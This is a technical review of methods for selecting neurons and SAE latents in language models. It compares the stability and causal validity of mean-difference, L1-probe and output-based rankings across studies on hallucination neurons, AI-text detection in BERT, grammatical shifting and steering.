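Antverg and Belinkov found a similar pattern in multilingual BERT. They compared the top 100 of 768 neurons from their mean-difference, linear and Gaussian rankings. Two random lists would share $100^2/768 \approx 13$ neurons on average, and three would share $100^3/768^2 \approx 1.7$. The overlap among the three rankings exceeded 1.7 in all 156 cases they tested, but this is a weak test because two shared neurons are enough to pass it. The linear and mean-difference rankings usually overlapped most, which they attribute to both methods selecting neurons that separate the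 classes.

They also compared the same ranking across languages. For grammatical number, the mean-difference lists for Spanish and French shared 70 of 100 neurons. Mean difference was the most consistent of the three methods across languages, and the Gaussian ranking rarely showed any consistency. Agreement across languages is better evidence than agreement between methods because the words differ in each language, although a confound that exists in both languages could still produce it.

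### Hallucination neurons

Agreement is how similar the neuron lists from different methods are on the same data, and stability is how little one method's list changes when the data change. Stability is especially important for claims that a small, specific set of neurons is responsible for a behaviour.

*H-Neurons* makes such a claim about hallucination, reporting that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons can predict whether an answer is false. The training data came from 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly in all ten. The paper measures the size of each neuron's contribution to its layer's output relative to the whole output. It then trains an L1 probe on these values and keeps the neurons with positive weights.

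Probes on the chosen neurons were more accurate than probes on equally many random neurons in 23 of 24 comparisons across six models and four sets of questions. On trivia questions for Gemma 3 4B, accuracy was 76.9% with the chosen neurons and 62.0% with random ones. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where accuracy was 43.1% with the chosen neurons and 50.6% with random ones. The probes also worked on biomedical questions, which the paper takes as evidence that the neurons capture general patterns of hallucination. The paper did not test whether the same neurons would be chosen from a different sample or dataset.

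*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* made that check in September 2026. It trained a separate L1 probe on each of three question sets, choosing from the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B:

| Questions | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Jaccard overlap between bootstrap samples | Also in an equally long L2 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
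| BioASQ (biomedical) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

A bootstrap sample draws examples at random with replacement until it is as large as the original dataset, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. An overlap of 0.47 means that two lists of ten typically share about six neurons. Two random lists of ten would almost never share any, so the agreement is far above chance, but it is too low to treat one list as definitive. The estimates are rough because they come from only five bootstrap samples.

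The correlations show that most of the selected neurons have possible substitutes, but a correlation of 0.7 is a loose standard. Two neurons correlated at 0.7 share about half of their variance, so the substitute may predict hallucination much less well. The paper also doesn't report how many unselected neurons have such a partner. If nearly all of them do, having a partner is a general property of the model's neurons and has little to do with hallucination.

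The last column compares the L1 list with the neurons that have the largest weights under an L2 penalty. The paper interprets the low overlap as a sign that L1 is selecting from groups of correlated neurons. This is plausible, but an L2 penalty can also rank good neurons too low when they have many near-copies. The low overlap therefore shows that the choice of penalty affects which neurons are listed, but it doesn't show which list is better.

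### Overlap across datasets

The same paper compared the lists from different question sets, and tested each probe on the other sets without retraining it:

| Question sets | Shared neurons | Jaccard overlap | AUC from first to second | AUC from second to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and BioASQ | 4 | 0.286 | 0.868 | 0.626 |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 1 | 0.077 | 0.721 | 0.684 |
| BioASQ and NQ-Open | 0 | 0 | 0.646 | 0.809 |

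No neuron appeared in all three lists. The paper calls the first two overlaps statistically significant, but it compares them with random choices from all 348,160 neurons, so even one shared neuron counts as significant. The overlap between samples of the same dataset is a more useful baseline. For TriviaQA this was only 0.47, so an overlap of 0.286 with BioASQ is a smaller drop than it first appears.

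The probes predicted better than chance on every other dataset, even when the neuron lists did not overlap. The NQ-Open and BioASQ lists shared no neurons, yet the NQ-Open probe reached an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ. A probe's success on new data therefore doesn't show that its neurons are the only ones carrying the information. These results support the claim in *H-Neurons* that sparse probes can detect hallucination across datasets, but they weaken the case for treating particular neurons as "the" hallucination neurons.

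The second study is not an exact replication. It used a different penalty strength, labelled answers more strictly, and selected 4 to 10 neurons in this model, compared with about 35 in the original. So the original list may have been more or less stable than the new ones.

### Neurons for AI-written text

Blicharz and Grunwald's study of BERT, also from September 2026, found more stable selections. They repeated the L1 selection 15 times for each of their six language models, using five cross-validation folds and three random seeds. The average Jaccard overlap between the 15 lists ranged from 0.67 for GPT-2 to 0.76 for GPT-4. Random lists of the same size would have an overlap below 0.01.

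They also measured stability for different sample sizes and penalty strengths. For GPT-4 texts, with the penalty parameter C fixed at 0.005, overlap rose steadily with the number of examples:

| Examples | Neurons selected | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.43 |
| 2,000 | 29 | 0.51 |
| 3,500 | 51 | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 65 | 0.68 |
| 7,500 | 80 | 0.75 |

The pattern was similar for the other five models, apart from a slight dip for LLaMA at 5,000 examples. However, with C fixed, the penalty weakens as the dataset grows, so the probe selects more neurons. Four other settings from the same grid hold the penalty constant by keeping nC at 10, so that only the sample size changes:

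| Examples | C | Neurons selected | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02 | 29 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 29 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 | 29 | 0.51 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 28 | 0.69 |

The effect of sample size is even clearer when the length of the list is nearly constant. Part of the increase probably comes from the samples having more texts in common. The team couldn't test samples of 10,000 because only one draw of that size was possible, so the pool seems to contain about 10,000 texts. If so, two random draws of 500 would share about 5% of their texts, and two draws of 5,000 would share half. The increase between 500 and 2,000 examples is the most convincing evidence that sample size matters, because two draws of 2,000 would share only about a fifth of their texts.

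Weakening the penalty selects more neurons but reduces the overlap. With 7,500 examples of GPT-4 text, overlap fell from 0.75 with 80 neurons to 0.54 with 283. The additional neurons have weaker associations, so small changes in the data more easily move them in or out of the list.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies differ in several ways that affect stability:

| | Hallucination neurons | AI-text neurons |
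|---|---|---|
| Candidate neurons | 348,160 | 9,216 |
| Examples | at most 2,000 per question set | 7,500 per language model |
| Neurons selected | 4–10 | 58–85 on average |
| Penalty strength | fixed in advance | tuned for stability |
| Examples that two training sets share | about 63% | 75–80% |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.45–0.69 | 0.67–0.76 |

Sample size may explain much of the gap. With 2,000 texts and the same C, the overlaps in the BERT study were between 0.46 and 0.62, about the same as for hallucination neurons. The BERT result is still somewhat more stable than the similar overlaps suggest, because its samples shared only about 20% of their texts, while bootstrap samples share far more.

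The number of candidates probably matters too. With 38 times as many neurons to choose from, each selected neuron is likely to have more substitutes, and more irrelevant neurons can be selected by chance. Neither study varied only the number of candidates, so the size of this effect is unknown. The short lists are unlikely to be the cause, because in the BERT study shorter lists were generally more stable at the largest sample size.

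Blicharz and Grunwald chose C and the sample size to maximise the lowest overlap among the six models, provided that each probe selected at least 50 neurons, so their results describe a favourable setting. With the weakest penalty they tried, overlap at 7,500 examples was between 0.44 and 0.54. Tuning for stability is reasonable when the goal is a reproducible list, but the result does not reliably indicate how stable a typical L1 probe is.

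The cross-validation training sets also share most of their texts. Each contains 80% of the data, so two from the same five-fold split have 75% of their texts in common, and two from different splits have about 80%. Comparing rankings from two halves of the data with no texts in common would be a harder test of stability.

As with the hallucination neurons, a list could be fairly stable within one dataset but differ greatly from the list for a closely related source of text. When the team compared the stable neurons (those in at least 12 of the 15 lists) of different language models, the average overlap was only 0.07, and the highest was 0.24.

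### Stability selection

Researchers can use stability to choose neurons as well as to evaluate a finished list. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed a procedure that works with almost any selection method:

1. Draw a random half of the examples, without replacement.
2. Run the selection method on that half, for example the Lasso at each of several penalty strengths.
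3. Repeat both steps many times. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) considers 100 repetitions sufficient in most situations.
4. For each variable and penalty strength, compute the share of halves in which the method selected the variable.
5. Keep the variables whose highest share reaches a cutoff π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

The method also works with a univariate score, by counting how often each neuron appears in the top k. Blicharz and Grunwald build their stable sets in a similar way, with a cutoff of 0.8, but their training sets contain 80% of the texts instead of half.

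Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the procedure on 115 bacterial samples, using measurements of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin production. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, which removed any real relationship between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. A Lasso with its penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled. When they used a randomised Lasso, which also varies the penalty on each variable at random, all six unshuffled genes came before any shuffled one. The six were fairly easy to detect because they had been picked from the 200 genes most associated with vitamin production.

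They also proved a limit on the expected number of false selections, V:

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1} \cdot \frac{q^2}{d},$$

where q is the average number of variables selected from each half, counting every penalty strength used, and d is the number of candidates. With 9,216 neurons, 74 selections per half and a cutoff of 0.9, the limit is 0.74 false selections. Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 raises it to about 3.

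The proof assumes that the selection method does at least as well as random guessing and that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption is doubtful for neurons, because an irrelevant neuron that is highly correlated with a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than one that is unrelated to everything.

Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If the Lasso picks exactly one of two near-identical neurons in every run, and each of them half the time, both have a selection share of 0.5 and miss the cutoff. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that a researcher can also count how often the Lasso selects at least one member of a group. For a group of correlated neurons, that share could be close to 1.

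### Are univariate rankings more stable?

A univariate score gives near-copies nearly the same rank, while the Lasso selects among them. Suppose a layer has ten groups of three near-copies, and the groups differ clearly in how strongly they are associated with the label. If the Lasso selects one neuron at random from each group, two runs share about three of their ten neurons, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.2. A univariate top ten contains the three strongest groups and one neuron from the fourth, so two such lists share at least nine neurons, for an overlap of about 0.88. The univariate list is more stable but contains less information, because it covers only four groups while the Lasso's covers all ten.

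Univariate rankings lose this advantage when many neurons have similar scores near the cutoff. If 30 neurons are equally associated with the label and their order varies at random between samples, two top-ten lists also have a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.2.

Direct measurements on neurons are scarce, but researchers have studied the same problem in gene expression, which also involves thousands of correlated variables. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, compared eight methods on four breast-cancer datasets. They selected genes from overlapping subsets of patients, from subsets with no patients in common, and from different datasets, then measured the share of genes that the lists had in common. They concluded that a simple t-test generally gave the best results across accuracy, stability and biological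 interpretability taken together. For two classes, the t-test gives the same ranking as the F-statistic.

The methods differed little in accuracy. With the classifier that worked best overall, 100 genes chosen by t-test gave an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for the Lasso and 0.62 for random genes. No method was significantly better than random selection. Haury and colleagues also found that combining lists from many resampled datasets, including a version of stability selection, generally did not help. This differs from the results on vitamin production, perhaps because that experiment used genes chosen for their strong association with the target.

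Other studies differ on how stable univariate scores are. In *Evaluation of Toxicogenomics Approaches for Assessing the Risk of Nongenotoxic Carcinogenicity*, the t-test and two other univariate tests gave the most accurate predictions but selected relatively inconsistent genes across different subsets of the data. *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* found that ranking by Spearman correlation was highly stable across repeated analyses of breast-cancer data. It is safest to measure stability on the data being analyzed, using lists of the same length for each method.

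### Stable rankings can be wrong

A ranking can be stable across samples and still be wrong. In an extreme example from the oncology study, the method with perfectly consistent rankings selected highly variable genes, sorting them by how much they vary between samples without using the label. Sorting neurons by their variance, or even by their position in the layer, would be just as reproducible and would reveal nothing about a concept.

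A score that uses the label can also give the same wrong ranking in every sample. In the earlier example where sentences about science usually had positive sentiment, the sentiment neuron had a mean difference of 2.7 for the label "science" and the science neuron had 2. With 1,000 such sentences, this gap is about eight standard errors even in a random half of the data, so mean difference would rank the sentiment neuron first in practically every half.

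Stability selection can't correct this kind of error. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) extends the procedure to pairs of halves with no examples in common. Its guarantees limit the number of variables in the final list that the underlying method would rarely select, regardless of which variables are truly relevant. Mean difference selects the sentiment neuron almost every time, so these limits don't apply to it. More sentences of the same kind would make its first place more secure, and the mistake would show up only in data where science and sentiment vary independently.

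## Experiments that change the selected neurons

Some neurons that rank highly for a label affect the network's output and others don't, so association with a label is only a rough guide to causal effect. Mean difference did best in a test that shifted neurons in BERT, but that test is biased towards neurons with a large mean difference. When researchers compared ways of choosing SAE latents to steer a language model, no score was consistently best.

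### Why prediction does not show use

An MLP neuron affects the rest of the network only through its outgoing weights. Suppose a neuron is active on every French text and no other text, but all its outgoing weights are zero. Its activation predicts the label perfectly, yet the network's output would be the same whatever that activation was. All five scores use only activations and labels, so they cannot detect this. In more realistic cases, later layers may hardly respond to what the neuron adds, or they may already get the same information from elsewhere.

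A neuron with the same activations in both classes may still strongly influence the output, so that removing it does a lot of damage unrelated to the label. An experiment therefore has to show both that the output changes and that the change is related to the label.

A researcher measures a neuron's effect by running the network twice on the same input, once normally and once with the neuron's activation replaced. Nothing else differs between the runs, so the replacement must have caused any difference in the output.

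### Ways to change a neuron

Take a neuron that averages 3 on French texts and 0 on English ones, in a dataset with equal numbers of each. On one French text its activation is 3.2. The common interventions change it as follows:

| Intervention | New activation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation: replace with zero | 0 | −3.2 |
| Mean ablation: replace with the average over the dataset | 1.5 | −1.7 |
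| Patching: replace with the value from an English text, here 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.1 |
| Scaling: multiply by a constant, here 2 | 6.4 | +3.2 |
| Shifting: move by the class-mean difference, here −3 | 0.2 | −3.0 |

Each method can create activations that the network would never produce by itself. Zero is a normal value for a ReLU neuron, but it is extreme for a hidden dimension that is usually near 50. The dataset average may also be unusual, as it is for the neuron in the example, which is near 0 or 3 on most texts and seldom near its average of 1.5. Patching uses a real value, but that value may never occur together with the activations of the other neurons. Patching also carries over everything else the neuron responds to, so the two inputs should be as similar as possible apart from the label. Scaling has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero. Shifting does, but the researcher has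 to choose the amount, and a large shift can push the neuron far outside its usual range.

### Choosing a control

Changing any group of neurons can damage a network, so the effect of changing the selected neurons means little without a comparison. The usual control is to change the same number of random neurons from the same layers. If changing the selected neurons lowers accuracy by 3 points and changing random ones lowers it by 2, only 1 point of the drop is specific to the selection.

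Random neurons are a weak control. Many MLP neurons are close to zero on a typical input, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. The selected neurons are often strongly active on the relevant inputs, so part of the difference in effect between the two groups may come from the size of the change in activation.

A stricter control ablates unselected neurons whose activations are highly correlated with those of the selected ones, so that the disturbance to the network is more comparable. If the effect is just as large, the selected neurons have no special role. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* proposes this control but leaves it for future work.

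### Ablating single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons with a clear and specific effect. They ablated a neuron that detects French by fixing it at zero for every token, then measured the language model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. In the smallest Pythia model, with about 12,000 neurons, the loss on French text rose by an average of 8%. Ablating such neurons had little effect on text outside the context they detect. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, ablating a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

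By contrast, removing single neurons that track facts about people barely affected the models' answers. In that test, the team gave the models a few worked examples and asked them to classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive. The effect may have been small because other neurons carry the same information.

Redundancy can hide a neuron's role. Suppose five neurons each have an activation of 1 when a text mentions a woman, and the model answers "female" if their sum exceeds 2. Ablating any one neuron lowers the sum from 5 to 4, so the answer stays the same even though the model uses all five. The answer changes only when at least three are ablated.

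When several neurons are near-copies of each other, ablating the top neurons of a univariate ranking is likely to remove them together, while ablating an L1 selection usually leaves most of them in place. A weak effect from ablating an L1 selection is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

### Ablating hallucination neurons

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* tests whether the neurons chosen by its L1 probes affect a model's answers. It multiplies their activations by 0 or 2 and measures the share of correct answers on 500 held-out questions, with five random seeds. The second model, MedGemma, is a medical version of Gemma:

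| Model and questions | Neurons | Unchanged | Multiplied by 0 | Multiplied by 2 | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 9 | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 7 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Changing the selected neurons lowers accuracy on TriviaQA by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for random neurons from the same layers. The selection therefore accounts for about 1 point, or five questions in 500.

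The paper concludes that the selected neurons have a significant causal effect beyond the random baseline. But its significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model, so it shows only that setting these neurons to zero has an effect, not that the effect is larger than for random neurons. The MedGemma result is a reason for caution, because suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while suppressing the selected ones lowered it by only 0.9. A more convincing test would suppress many random sets of neurons and count how often accuracy drops at least as much as it does with the selected set.

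The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy in both models, but it should have raised accuracy if the neurons simply promoted false answers. One possible reason is that the paper, unlike the original *H-Neurons* study, also keeps neurons with negative weights, which may be more active when the answer is correct.

### Shifting neurons for grammar

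Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings by how well modifying each ranking's top neurons changed one grammatical property of a word. The rankings came from mean difference, the weights of a linear classifier, and a Gaussian classifier, as in their probing experiments. The tests covered tense, number and gender in English, Spanish and French.

Multilingual BERT receives a sentence and predicts the word at each position, including words that are visible in the input. The team changed the top k neurons of every word that has the property, in one layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then compared the predicted word with the original:

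- The error rate is the share of words that the model no longer predicts correctly.
- "Correct lemma, wrong value" is the share of words for which only the chosen property changes. A lemma is a word's dictionary form. In a test of tense, a change from "makes" to "made" counts, but "make" and "prepared" do not.

The second measure makes the test specific to the label, because a damaged model can make many errors without making any of the intended kind.

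Zero ablation barely worked. In most cases the team could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. Removing 600 to 700 produced many errors, but most of the predictions were meaningless punctuation. The rankings did not differ clearly, and removing the lowest-ranked neurons first sometimes gave better results than removing the highest-ranked ones first.

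Shifting was much more effective. To change a word from value z to value z′, such as from present to past, the team moved each selected neuron in the direction of the new class average:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,(m_{z',j} - m_{z,j}).$$

Here $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $m_{z,j}$ is its average on words with value z. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ falls from β for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. The experiments used β = 8, chosen after trying values from 1 to 12. Smaller values changed the property less often, and larger ones caused more unintended errors.

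For Spanish gender in layer 2, the two interventions gave these results with the top 50 neurons by mean difference:

| Intervention | Error rate | Correct lemma, wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 1% | 0% |
| Shifting | 49% | 37% |

A null result from ablation can be misleading. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero has almost no effect, but shifting them towards the other class has a large one. Redundancy could explain the difference, because the remaining neurons still indicate the original gender after ablation, while a large enough shift can outweigh them.

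To compare rankings, the team added neurons until the share of correct changes stopped rising by much. The table gives the share at that point, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Property | Layer | Mean difference | Linear weights | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 0.38 (30) | 0.39 (60) | 0.26 (150) |
| English tense | 7 | 0.34 (30) | 0.37 (50) | 0.34 (70) |
| English tense | 12 | 0.46 (30) | 0.51 (60) | 0.41 (120) |
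| Spanish number | 2 | 0.35 (60) | 0.28 (110) | 0.19 (100) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 0.25 (30) | 0.26 (50) | 0.20 (40) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 0.40 (80) | 0.23 (150) | 0.16 (140) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 0.37 (50) | 0.29 (50) | 0.25 (80) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 0.33 (30) | 0.29 (50) | 0.31 (50) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 0.35 (60) | 0.26 (130) | 0.16 (110) |

Mean difference had the highest share in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, property and layer, and linear weights had the highest in the other 5. Mean difference also needed fewer neurons than linear weights in 20 of the 24. The Gaussian ranking, which had chosen the best small sets for prediction, usually came last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that mean difference tends more than the other two rankings to select neurons that the model uses.

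The result is weaker in XLM-R, another multilingual model. Mean difference led in 11 of the 24 combinations and linear weights in 8, with 5 ties. In three monolingual models, mean difference again led in most cases.

### Does the shift favour mean difference?

The experiment shifts each neuron in proportion to the gap between its class averages, which is also what the mean-difference ranking sorts by. For a property with two values, the squared length of the shift is $\sum_j \alpha_j^2 D_j^2$, where $D_j$ is neuron j's mean difference. Since the coefficients $\alpha_j$ fall with rank, sorting the neurons by $|D_j|$ maximizes this sum, so mean difference gets the largest shift of any ranking when all use the same β.

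Suppose mean difference ranks a neuron with a gap of 2 first, and another method ranks a neuron with a gap of 0.5 first. If the intervention shifts each neuron by 8 times its gap, the first moves by 16 and the second by 4. If the model is equally sensitive to both per unit of activation, the first has four times the effect because it moves further. A suppressor with a gap of zero, which a linear classifier might rank highly, would not move.

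The same problem affects the comparison with reversed rankings. Antverg and Belinkov found that shifting the lowest-ranked neurons had no effect on the output. For mean difference, this result largely follows from the test's design, because those neurons have almost no gap between their means and so the shift barely changes them.

Larger shifts would also explain why mean difference caused more unintended changes. In the Spanish example, 12% of words changed in some way besides gender. The team attributes the higher error rate to neurons that the model also uses for other properties, but their test can't separate this explanation from the effect of larger shifts.

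The size of the shifts explains only part of the results. For English tense, linear weights did better than mean difference in every layer of multilingual BERT, XLM-R and the English-only model, although their shifts can't have been larger. A large gap between means is an advantage for someone who only wants to change the output by shifting neurons. But the experiment doesn't establish that mean difference is better at finding the neurons a model relies on. Testing that would require rescaling the shifts so that every ranking moves the activations by the same total distance. Ablation avoids this bias and showed no advantage for mean difference, but its effects were too weak to rule one out.

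### Weighting the difference by the gradient

A neuron's effect depends both on how far its activation moves and on how sensitive the output is to it. For a small change, the effect on an output M, such as the model's log-probability for a particular word, is approximately

$$\Delta M \approx \sum_j \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_j}\,\Delta x_j.$$

Setting $\Delta x_j$ to the class gap $D_j$ gives each neuron a score of $D_j$ times its gradient. If the researcher uses the difference between two particular inputs instead, the score estimates the effect of patching and is known as attribution patching. The three neurons below show how the product can change a ranking:

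| | Gap D | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Ranking by mean difference puts neuron 1 first, although the output hardly depends on it. Ranking by gradient puts neuron 3 first, although its average activation is the same in both classes. Ranking by the product of mean difference and gradient puts neuron 2 first.

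Gurnee and colleagues describe gradient-based and intervention-based methods as too slow or too coarse for finding precise neurons in large models. Speed is less of a problem for this score, because one backward pass per input gives the gradient for every neuron, whereas patching neurons separately requires a run per neuron.

The approximation can fail for large changes and redundant neurons. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and $x_1 + x_2$, and both neurons have an activation of 1. Both gradients are zero, and removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. The product would rank both neurons last, so it is best used to choose candidates for real interventions on single neurons or groups.

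### Flipping the prediction of a probe

Blicharz and Grunwald used patching to test the BERT neurons they had selected with L1 regularization for detecting AI-written text. They replaced these neurons' activations on a human-written text with those from an AI-written text in the same domain, such as news or book excerpts. A separate probe, trained on all 9,216 neurons and then fixed, classified the text before and after the replacement.

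The probe's prediction flipped from human to AI for between 1.1% and 8.2% of texts, depending on which language model wrote the AI texts. This was about 10 to 16 times the rate for the same number of random neurons. Between 0.7% and 5.7% of predictions flipped from AI to human, which was 7 to 12 times the rate for random neurons.

They describe this as evidence of a causal role, but what flips is the prediction of an external probe. The patched activations never pass through the rest of BERT. If a selected neuron is in layer 3, the activations in layers 4 to 12 stay exactly as they were. The probe's output is a weighted sum, so the effect of patching a set S is simply

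$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j\,(x_j^{\text{donor}} - x_j^{\text{target}}),$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight for neuron j. A researcher could calculate this from stored activations without running BERT again. The average change is the sum of $w_j D_j$, which is the gradient-weighted score with the probe in place of the network.

The second linear classifier relies more on the selected neurons than on random ones. This is unsurprising, because the classifier used to select them was trained for the same task. The result gives no evidence about which neurons BERT itself uses. BERT does not classify texts as AI-written or not, so a test of its behaviour would have to change the neurons in one layer, run the later layers, and check whether BERT's word predictions change.

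As reported earlier, mean ablation of the same neurons hardly changed the probe's accuracy for most of the language models. Blicharz and Grunwald attribute the difference between ablation and patching to redundancy, but the size of the change to the neurons also contributes. When the classes are the same size, the overall average lies halfway between the class averages, so mean ablation moves the probe's output only about half as far on average as patching does.

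### Choosing SAE latents for steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, to push the text towards some property. Unlike flipping a probe, it measures an effect on the model's own behaviour. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four rules for choosing which SAE latents to use:

- the difference in average activation between positive and negative examples
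- the difference in how often the latent is active
- a combination that keeps latents selected by both of those rules
- the mutual information between the latent's activations and the model's behaviour

Each chosen latent has a direction in the layer's activation space. The steering vector adds up these directions, weighted by the latents' average activations, and subtracts those of latents that are more active on negative examples. The table shows the percentage of successful outputs for two models on three tasks. In the knowledge-conflict task, information in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training:

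| Method | Llama: conflicts | Llama: sentiment | Llama: detoxification | Gemma: conflicts | Gemma: sentiment | Gemma: detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Class-mean difference of the raw activations | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Latents by mean difference | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 58.5 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| Latents by frequency | 68.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 72.9 |
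| Latents by both | 70.0 | 45.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Latents by mutual information | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |

Steering improved results under every rule, so latents associated with the desired output tend to influence it. But the best rule depends on the task and the model. For sentiment, mutual information ranked first of the four rules in Llama and last in Gemma. Many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 3 points for knowledge conflicts in Llama.

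As in the BERT experiment, mean difference may have an advantage because it tends to produce large steering vectors. A latent's weight in the vector is its average activation, which equals its mean difference if the latent is active only on positive examples. Even so, mean difference came first only for detoxification.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the exact order of the latents matters. They kept the top 50 and replaced those ranked 51 to 100 with 50 chosen at random from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 random draws, some of the mixed sets steered better than the original top 100, so the top 100 is not the best possible set. This is a modest finding, because if latents ranked 51 to 150 were all about equally useful, many of the draws would be better by chance. As the number of latents increased to 1,500, steering success usually rose quickly at first, then levelled off or fell.

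They attribute part of the problem to SAEs splitting one concept across several similar latents, some of which get a low score. To address this, they take top-ranked latents and add others with similar directions, giving less weight to less similar ones. This raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of rule, task and model, typically by about 1 point and at most by 4.5.

### Selecting latents by their effect on the output

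Instead of improving a score based on activations, a researcher can rank latents by what happens when they are changed. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate latents that detect something in the input from latents that promote something in the output. For each latent, they first list the 20 tokens that its direction most favours when it is multiplied by the model's output matrix. They then compute two scores:

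- The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that occur on tokens from this list.
- The output score measures how much the probability of the listed tokens rises when the latent is strongly amplified on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

The output score is the increase in $(1 - r/|V|)\,p$ that the amplification causes, where p is the probability of the listed token that the model ranks highest, r is that token's rank, and |V| is the vocabulary size.

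The two scores were rarely both high. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma activated strongly on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Moderate amplification had no useful effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. In general, high input scores occurred in early layers and high output scores in late ones. A latent that is ideal for detecting a concept may therefore be a poor choice for making the model write about it.

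Arad and colleagues tested the output score by generating text with randomly chosen latents and counting the listed tokens. The average was about 0.5–0.6 per text for all latents and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. This test is also partly circular, because the same token list defines both the output score and success. The improvement still shows that the effect carries over from one short prompt to longer texts with other beginnings.

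AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent test. Arad and colleagues report these scores for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, along with results from the original AxBench paper:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Class-mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
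| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement from selecting the right latents, but that compares their best filter with the original AxBench result. Compared with their own unfiltered latents, the score rises by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. About three quarters of the gain in layer 31 was present before any filtering, so it must come from other differences in how they steered the model. The filtered averages also appear to leave out concepts whose latents failed the threshold, which would make the remaining concepts easier on average than the full set used for the other methods.
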